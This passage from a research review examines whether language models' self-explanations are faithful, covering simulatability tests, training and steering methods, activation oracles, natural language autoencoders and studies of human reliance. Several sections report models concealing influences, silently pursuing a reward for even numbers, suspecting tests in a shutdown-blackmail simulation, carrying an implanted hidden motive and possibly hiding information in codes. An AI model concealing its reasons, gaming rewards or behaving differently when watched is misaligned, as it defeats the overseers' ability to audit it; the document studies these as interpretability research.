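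Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency too. They argue that a faithful explanation must draw on the input in the same proportions as the answer did. This is open to doubt, because a letter that correctly tells the applicant that her savings made no difference has to draw on the information about her savings, which the decision ignored.

Their main argument is right about how a model works inside. He, Wu and colleagues showed that two networks can produce identical outputs in different ways, so comparing outputs cannot show how a network produced them. But the refused applicant mostly wants to know what would have changed the decision, and she can learn that from a model whose explanations match its decisions across many altered applications.

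### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests of their time. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models' self-explanations.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Language models undermine it because even a single model can give different answers and explanations when run again on the same prompt. If a decision changes after someone adds a word to the prompt, it might have changed anyway. Siegel and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model always choose the most probable next word. Testers can also repeat each run and check whether the decision changes more often with the added word than without it.

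Language models can give different answers to inputs that look the same to people, even when the only difference is a missing comma. This makes it harder to interpret tests that rely on the prediction assumption, the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity to small changes separately, for example by making edits that should not matter and counting how often the answer changes. Still, if a comma can decide whether an applicant gets a loan, a letter that explains the decision only by her income is incomplete.

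Tests that delete or mask words rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This assumption fails when reasons overlap, as when either low income or late payments would be enough for a refusal. Language models are also harder to test this way because they can fall back on general knowledge. They may still label a review as positive after every word that expresses a feeling has been removed, or refuse to answer because the text is unnatural. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a model gives the same answer after its stated reason is removed, this can itself be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

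They conclude that researchers should also judge explanations by whether people can act on them. Researchers still need faithfulness tests because, as they add, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help readers predict a model's other answers, rather than looking for particular words in the explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because for religious reasons people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was factually correct but misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer.

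Chen and colleagues call the quality that this explanation lacks counterfactual simulatability. They measured it in four steps:

1. A language model reads an explanation and writes up to ten related questions.
2. People judge which answer the explanation implies for each question. The researchers discard questions for which it implies none.
3. The model that wrote the explanation answers the remaining questions.
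4. The share of its answers that match what people inferred is the explanation's precision.

They also measured generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. An explanation that applies only to sandwiches in Casablanca is less general than one that applies to any food.

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. When a model had to defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with its precision, so training a model to write explanations that people like would not necessarily make them more precise.

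Some of the questions test a model's knowledge more than its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader needs to know what weight the model would use for the bill. If that weight is wrong, the answer could surprise the reader even though the model compares weights exactly as it described.

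The explanation also influences its own test, since the questions come from it. A cautious explanation that implies little leads to few questions, and they may be easy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for basing the test on something the explanation cannot affect.

Yes-or-no questions are also simpler than much of what language models do. Nobody could predict a whole summary word for word, for instance, so for such tasks *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) checks whether the text a model generates for a new input contains the pieces of information that a reader of the explanation would expect.

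### How much an explanation adds

A precision of 80% doesn't reveal how much of the prediction came from the explanation. Someone who knows only that the lender refused an applicant would guess that it would also refuse a nearly identical one, and would usually be right. The researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measured predictions with and without the explanation. For one of their datasets, on heart disease, the test works like this:

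1. The model under test reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another profile from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees both profiles and the first answer, and predicts what the model under test will answer for the second patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
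4. The model under test reads the second profile and answers, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning they made 30% fewer errors with the explanation. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

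This test should keep working as models improve. A better model should still change its diagnosis when the patient's details change in a way that matters, so there will be a change to explain. The hint experiments, by contrast, need a model that follows hints, and few random insertions change a strong model's answer. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

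The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, and GPT-5.2 reached 35%.

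The NSG rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Parcalabescu and Frank also could not establish a relation between size and self-consistency. Very small models probably explain themselves badly, and making models larger stops helping fairly early. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The Qwen 3 models' short explanations for the user led to better predictions than the reasoning that came before them, which was about five times as long.

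### Misleading explanations

The NSG varied widely by topic. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people. For some models, explanations of the dilemmas made the model's behavior harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B's explanations, for example, had an NSG of −30%.

In one of these dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between four men and four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. The men died in both versions. The stated principle explains only one of these decisions, while sparing women would explain both. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

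The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with the other reported models in between. The label is too strong for some of these cases, because the count doesn't exclude cases the predictors would have gotten wrong without the explanation.

Chance explains some of the remaining errors. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to work out the best score anyone could achieve by always predicting the model's most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this limit was an NSG of 78%, and its explanations reached 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91%, and its explanations reached 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall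 from 100%. A faithful explanation would also state that the decision was close, but the researchers never saw one that did.

### Who does the predicting

NSG depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The strongest predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, made fewer such mistakes without explanations, so it had less to gain. Its accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%, while Qwen 3 32B's rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. The ranking of the 18 models was fairly similar whichever predictor the researchers used, so NSG is better for comparing models than for measuring how faithful any one of them is.

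All five predictors were language models, and people seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models on yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Each participant saw a question, the answer a "robot" had given (GPT-4, for the human participants) and a follow-up question. They then predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

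| Who predicted | Gain in accuracy from the explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | About 30 percentage points |
| Stronger language model | About 15 percentage points |
| 28 people | 2 percentage points |

The people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of their larger gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

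The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their participants had the narrower task of judging what the explanation logically implied. An explanation that scores well with language-model predictors may therefore not help a loan applicant.

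Results also depend on how researchers construct the follow-up questions. Hong and Roth compared seven methods, including changing "all" to "some" and adding background facts. People's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the method, and the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. With 100 predictions for each method, the differences in the explanations' effect could easily be due to chance.

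The participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but misled participants when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Some participants changed correct predictions because of such a detail. One expected the model to judge police work dangerous because an explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

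### Whether helping prediction is the same as being faithful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do. But an explanation can be faithful without helping any human reader. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights. The weights are completely accurate because they determine every answer the model will give, but a loan applicant couldn't use them to predict those answers.

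Explanations can also help prediction without describing the model's own reasoning. To test this, the researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each self-explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. That second model had no access to the first model's workings and was explaining its own answer. Its explanations still provided most of the benefit:

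| Model under test | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The table shows averages for the three strongest models in each family. The differences are small but statistically significant, and they appear even when the other model is stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 about a similar employee with more education and more years at the company, and it predicted that she would stay. All five predictors anticipated this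 answer when given GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

Such cases suggest that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. It may come partly from the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which other models aren't given. But the Gemma 3 models' own explanations had a small advantage even though these models write no such reasoning.

The much larger benefit that the borrowed explanations also provided has two possible causes. Different models may weigh the facts similarly, as most credit models do with late payments, so an explanation of one is accurate for the other. Alternatively, the explanations may help for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Predictors expected the answer to change too often, and any confident defence of the first answer might have persuaded them that it would stay the same. The experiment does not distinguish between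 these possibilities.

The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points covers only the information in a model's self-explanations that another model would not have guessed, so it does not measure faithfulness either. A refusal letter that correctly gives a very low income as the reason is faithful, even though any outsider would have written the same. The part of the NSG that reflects faithful explanation is therefore probably between this advantage and the full 11% to 37%.

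## Making a model's account of itself more faithful

Developers can use any test that scores explanations to train a model to write better ones. The model explains many decisions, the developers score the explanations, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and steer it, as it writes, towards the evidence behind its decision. Or they can ignore what it writes and have another model translate its internal activity into words. All of these methods depend on a measurement, and an explanation can still be wrong in any way the measurement doesn't detect.

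### Rewarding the right mentions

Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning an added detail if and only if the detail had changed their answer. With loan applications, one step of this training would look like this:

1. The model decides on an application.
2. The researchers add one detail, such as a sentence in slang, and the model decides again.
3. The model writes 16 explanations of the second decision.
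4. A program searches each explanation for the added detail. An explanation earns 1 point if it mentions a detail that changed the decision, or leaves out a detail that didn't. Otherwise it earns nothing.
5. Training makes the explanations that scored better than the rest of the 16 more probable.

The experiments used questions about sentence pairs and social situations, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The added detail was either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B." Half of the additions in the data changed the model's answer. A model that mentioned every addition, or none, would therefore have scored only half the points.

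The table gives phi-CCT, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations mentioned. The last column covers two common-sense datasets that the researchers kept out of training.

| Model and type of addition | Before training | After training | After training, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
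| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The models clearly learned to report influences of the kind they had trained on. The score of 0.691 is less typical, since the other three scores on unfamiliar datasets are far lower. The opinions also came from a short list of templates, so a model could recognise them on new questions more easily than it could recognise a random word.

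Before this training, the models might have left out an influence because they had no information about it, or because they didn't use the information they had. To distinguish these possibilities, Cheah and colleagues trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from near zero to about 0.66 in the best case. But learning to detect an influence evidently doesn't teach a model to disclose it, because the same copies still left out the influential words when they had to explain their answers, often with a stock remark that the word had not affected the decision.

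This result is weaker evidence about whether models have access to their own workings. On the other datasets, the correlation stayed below 0.14, so the copies may just have learned which kinds of words tend to matter in the training questions, something an outsider could also learn. Binder and colleagues checked for this by training a second model on the same examples, but this experiment had no such comparison.

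Training on one kind of addition hardly helped with the other. The paper highlights one exception, a score of 0.178 for Llama. According to the text, Llama had trained on random words and was then explaining answers that an opinion had changed, which would suggest that it had learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But in the paper's table, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words. The score for training on random words and testing on opinions is 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training.

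### Points for the wrong reasons

A model under this kind of training might find ways to earn points without explaining itself better. Cheah and colleagues checked whether models copied long stretches of the prompt to make sure that the added word appeared. The share of copied words did not rise significantly in the explanations that correctly mentioned an addition. They also checked whether models wrote less to lower the risk of mentioning something irrelevant. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the addition out, and the researchers warn that shorter explanations may omit context that people need for oversight.

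One of their published examples shows another problem. The question describes Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions and gets straight to the point, and asks what Remy will want to do next. The model first chose "give directions in an organized fashion". When the researchers added the word "tutorially" to that option, the model switched to an answer about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, it explained that Remy would be concise, without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full point because it contains "tutorially". But it doesn't indicate that the word changed the answer, and it contradicts the answer the model had just given.

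The program can also reject a good explanation. In another example, the question was whether a woman posing as a soccer player was "smilingly" doing a shoot. The added word changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe", and even before training, Qwen correctly explained that nothing in the text confirmed that she was smiling. The program gave this explanation no reward, apparently because it did not count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly". Training with this reward therefore favours explanations that contain the exact word over those that give the right reason. A loan refusal letter that said "We read your whole application, including the informal parts" could be rewarded without telling the applicant that she was refused because of her tone.

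Phi-CCT also falls when influential additions are rare, so these scores, which come from evenly balanced data, are higher than they would be in normal use. A model that mentions 83% of the influential additions and 17% of the others scores 0.66 on balanced data, but would score about 0.20 if only 1.4% of additions were influential.

The records of which additions changed the answer were collected from the model before training. Training may have changed the model's decisions, in which case the model would be rewarded for describing decisions it no longer makes. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the decisions changed, or whether the models still answered as well as before.

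For a lender, the main limit is that the model is rewarded only for disclosing influences that a developer thought to include in the training. A developer could include the features that Arcuschin and colleagues found to affect loan decisions, such as religion and tone, but nobody has reported whether that works. The model would probably still omit any feature missing from the training, since learning to disclose one kind of influence carried over so poorly to another.

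### Teaching by example

A developer could also show the model good explanations to imitate, but nobody has a collection of explanations known to be true. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built substitutes by measuring which word of a text mattered most to the model's answer. They hid each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's label fell:

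influence of a word = p(label | whole text) − p(label | text without the word)

The word with the largest influence became the explanation, in one of three styles. If the model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative and "hate" has the most influence, the explanations are:

| Style | What the model has to write | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The most important word | "hate" |
| Redaction | The text with that word hidden | "I ____ waking up early." |
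| Counterfactual | A small edit that would reverse the label | "I love waking up early." |

Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu 2, a language model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such explanations. To test each new explanation, they hid the word it named or made the edit it proposed, then checked whether the label changed. After training, the label changed more often in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. For example, when the smaller model named the most important word for a text's sentiment, the rate rose from 12% to 30%.

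The trained model's rate of 30% was close to the best it could have learned from these examples, since the explanations in them reached only 34%. Even a perfect one-word explanation would usually fail the test, because in most texts hiding the most influential word doesn't change the label.

Training a model to explain itself in one style also improved its explanations in the others. For example, a model that had learned to name the word behind its label became better at editing the text to reverse the label. This would be useful for tailoring, because a developer may not have to train the model separately for applicants who want to contest a refusal and for those who want to reapply. However, all three styles are based on the same information, the most influential word, and none is a letter in ordinary prose.

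Hiding one word at a time also misses overlapping reasons. In "I hate this awful alarm", "hate" and "awful" would probably both get low scores because hiding either one leaves the other in place, and the training example might then name a word that hardly mattered.

### Matching the answer and the explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, worked with full explanations instead of single words. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, they compared each word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. They ranked the words by each contribution and gave a score of 1 if the two rankings were identical and 0 if they were unrelated. They used two faster attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients, because Parcalabescu and Frank's version takes more than four minutes per example. Layer integrated gradients tracks how sensitive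 the output is to each word as the input changes from blank to complete.

For each question, the model wrote five explanations. The researchers picked the two whose rankings matched the answer best and worst, then used direct preference optimization to make explanations like the better one more probable.

The gains were modest. When Llama 3.1 8B answered common-sense questions, the average match, measured with LIME, rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the match for the worst of five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Picking the best of five explanations from the untrained model would have given 0.31. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the match for the worst explanation went from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Admoni and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is practically no change. Training Llama only to imitate the best explanations, with no bad ones for comparison, lowered the average to 0.11.

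Some of the improvement may come from changes in the answers rather than in the explanations. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the average match rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 0.227 when it explained the untrained model's answers. Training may therefore have changed what the model relied on when it answered, whereas a lender would want the explanations to improve without changing how the model makes decisions.

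Models trained with one attribution method improved little when measured with another. Admoni and colleagues report that LIME and layer integrated gradients agreed moderately about which explanations were best. The two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time and overlapped in their top three about 60% of the time. But picking at random from five explanations would produce the same figures. So an explanation that scores well under LIME may be no better than average under layer integrated gradients, and the training can't show which method is right.

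The score also doesn't measure what an explanation says about the words it draws on. "Your late payments helped you" probably depends on the payment record as much as "Your late payments counted against you" does, so the two could score about the same. People would not notice the change from training either. Three annotators rated the explanations 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility before training and 2.88 after.

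### Steering without training

*Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) also starts from attribution scores but doesn't retrain the model. When a language model writes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets. After the model has made its decision, an attribution method scores every input token. While the model writes its explanation, software adjusts its attention in line with those scores, which guides the model towards the evidence behind the decision.

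If late payments had weighed heavily in a refusal, this would push the model to draw on them as it wrote the letter. The scores act directly on the writing process here, whereas a narrator only receives them in its prompt.

Alon and colleagues used counterfactuals to test explanations and found that the explanations were often unfaithful. Their method made explanations significantly more faithful across several models, benchmarks and prompts. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it also avoids the problem of the model's decisions shifting while it learns to explain them.

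Any mistake in the scores still carries over into the explanation. An informal tone, for example, is spread across a whole application, so scores for individual tokens may not show that it mattered. The explanation can also be false even when it draws on the right part of the application. A model that attends closely to the late payments could still describe them as a minor point, and a lender would have to rerun the application without them to find out how much they mattered.

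### Asking another model

A model's written account may leave out something that its internal activity contains. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, called an oracle, that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle has extra training that lets it take activations as input alongside ordinary text, so a user can ask it a question such as "What is this model trying to do?"

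In the standard training, the oracle answers questions in conversation about what activations contain, makes yes-or-no classifications, and predicts the text before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results, even on tasks very different from those used in training.

In one demonstration, the target model had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying that word. The word was "tree", and the oracle identified both the word and the model's goal.

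It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answer comes from the model's reasoning or just from the conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. In the loan case, an oracle might work out from the activations that the applicant had a low income and late payments, and reply that these led to the refusal. Someone who had only read the application would give the same answer, and it might be wrong. Taboo is a better test than most because the secret word isn't in the text, though an ordinary reader might guess it from the model's hints.

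*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers and positions at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better way of training on unlabelled text. Labelled questions are limited because researchers must already know the answers, usually from the prompt. They can teach an oracle to report an applicant's income, but they don't know why the model refused her, so the oracle has to answer that question by extending what it learned from easier ones.

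### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the describing and rebuilding networks together, starting from two copies of the model under study, to make this quantity small:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

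Here h is the original activation, z is the description, and R(z) is the activation the second copy rebuilds from z. The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions capture. Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the descriptions were nonsense. So they first trained the describing copy on another model's summaries of the text up to that point, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8, while a penalty kept the descriptions readable.

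The two copies could in theory have developed a private code that hid information from readers in the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of word. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

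The descriptions can reveal things that the model leaves out of its answers. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on its own answer. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, it had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

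### Checking a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these descriptions against other evidence. For the sum, they traced the calculation with the same kind of method that had revealed how Claude adds 36 and 59. The tracing also showed an early result ending in 91, which influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did. For the Russian replies, the faulty data supported the description.

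They also tested whether the content of a description affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the instructions showed that the model would receive a reward for even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The test of the description had four steps:

1. The first copy describes the activation at the end of the line of code. The description mentions that even numbers earn a reward.
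2. The researchers change "reward" to "penalty" in the description.
3. The second copy rebuilds an activation from each version, and the researchers calculate the difference between them.
4. They add this difference to the model's real activation and let it answer.

The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that the activation represented the reward and that the reward influenced the answer. In a similar test, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme changed the rhyme only about half the time.

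A lender would need a check of this kind because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. The descriptions often mention facts that a model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. A description that includes "The applicant is a woman" doesn't show that her gender affected the refusal. Editing the description to "a man" and steering the model with the difference might show whether it did. Changing her gender in the application and running the model again would be simpler, and wouldn't require access to the model's internals.

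### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false claims. For the rabbit couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

False claims about the text were common at the start of training and about as common at the end, even though the rebuilt activations became more accurate. The training score does little to discourage them. On average, deleting a true claim from a description left the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in a particular description. Denamganaï's comparisons showed the same weakness.

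Claims about the general theme are more often true than names, quotations and other specifics, and claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more often true than those that appear once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading for themes and confirming any finding by another method before fully trusting it. That advice suits an engineer looking for hypotheses, but it would not suit an applicant reading a refusal letter, who needs to know whether the model counted two late payments or three.

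Readers can check an invented quotation against the original text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way, and the error rates don't cover such claims. For example, a description may say that the model suspects someone is testing it. In one simulation, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had the chance to blackmail him. It declined and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test and 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

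Nobody can observe what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. As they expected, it was higher for tests than for real use, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. But both comparisons also change the text, so a describing model that reconstructed the text and judged for itself whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern. A further check, which steered the model's awareness of being tested, is less open to this objection because it acts on the model rather than the prompt.

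The method has also had some success where investigators did not know what to look for. Anthropic gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, auditors who could read the descriptions identified it in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but those with other tools did so in less than 3%.

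The method also takes hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, and in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical to run it on every token of a long conversation.

The need for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's activations for misbehaviour that never appears in its text.

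## What generated explanations do to readers' judgment

Few readers of an explanation will rerun the target model or look at its activations. A loan officer may have a minute to decide whether to follow software that shows an estimated risk of 0.60 and a paragraph about low income and late payments. Researchers study such readers in two ways. Some ask readers whether they understand and trust the model, while others give them a task with a known answer and record how often they get it right and how often they follow the AI. Explanations tend to get much better results in the first kind of study than in the second.

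### What readers report

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts produced by SHAP, LIME and similar methods, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the explanations from an image of the chart and some background on the model. The participants then rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 5:

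| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with GPT-4o and 63 other people had similar results.

Like the XAIstories readers' view that the narratives were convincing, these ratings show only that people like having the text. Participants had no questions to answer about the charts and no decisions to get right, so the ratings can't show whether anyone understood the charts better. Some of the added trust may also have had little to do with understanding. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to mention any improvements in accuracy, and the circuit board explanation ended with the statement that inspectors who used such heatmaps caught 93% of defects,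 up from 82%. That gives even someone who can't read the chart a reason to trust the system.

Each explanation had six parts, but people spent only about 5% longer on the pages with explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The text may have made the charts quicker to read, or many people may have skimmed it. Only 75 of the 128 people passed every attention check, but their ratings rose by about as much as the whole group's.

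### What readers decide

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues measured people's decisions in an experiment. GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a class, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and then explained its prediction. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time.

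The explanations made no significant difference to how often people were right. But people followed GPT-4o significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The mildly persuasive version had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising as the text became more persuasive, but it tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

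Reliance can rise without any gain in accuracy. When there are only two possible answers:

accuracy = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × (1 − r₂)

Here a is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, r₁ is how often the reader follows a right prediction, and r₂ is how often she follows a wrong one. Suppose the lender's software is right 70% of the time, and a loan officer follows 85% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones:

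0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.715

With explanations, she follows 88% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones:

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.715

She now follows the software in 82% of cases instead of 78%, and her decisions are no better. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is still worrying because it appeared even though participants got immediate feedback on every case, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

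The persuasive versions had no clear advantage on any measure. About 23% of the people who read them were right more often than GPT-4o, compared with about 31% of those who read neutral explanations or none, though this difference was not significant. People who read the extreme version took much longer to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

### Tests with language models as readers

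*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-generated explanations of electricity forecasts are useful. The same team had earlier compared language models and prompts for writing such explanations, and for this study it used a combination that had earned high marks for quality. It collected 2,730 judgments on five tasks, all made by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations, with no human participants.

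| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast will change when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week, after five examples with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

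Only the last difference is statistically significant. The other four results don't rule out a moderate benefit, because the estimates are imprecise.

The second experiment also included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. With the placebo, 45.8% of the models' answers were correct, about the same as with the real explanation. The models rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text contains. The evidence for this is thin, since the rise with the placebo just missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, confidence rose mainly when the models received SHAP scores together with figures on the forecasting model's accuracy, and adding the explanation did not raise it significantly further.

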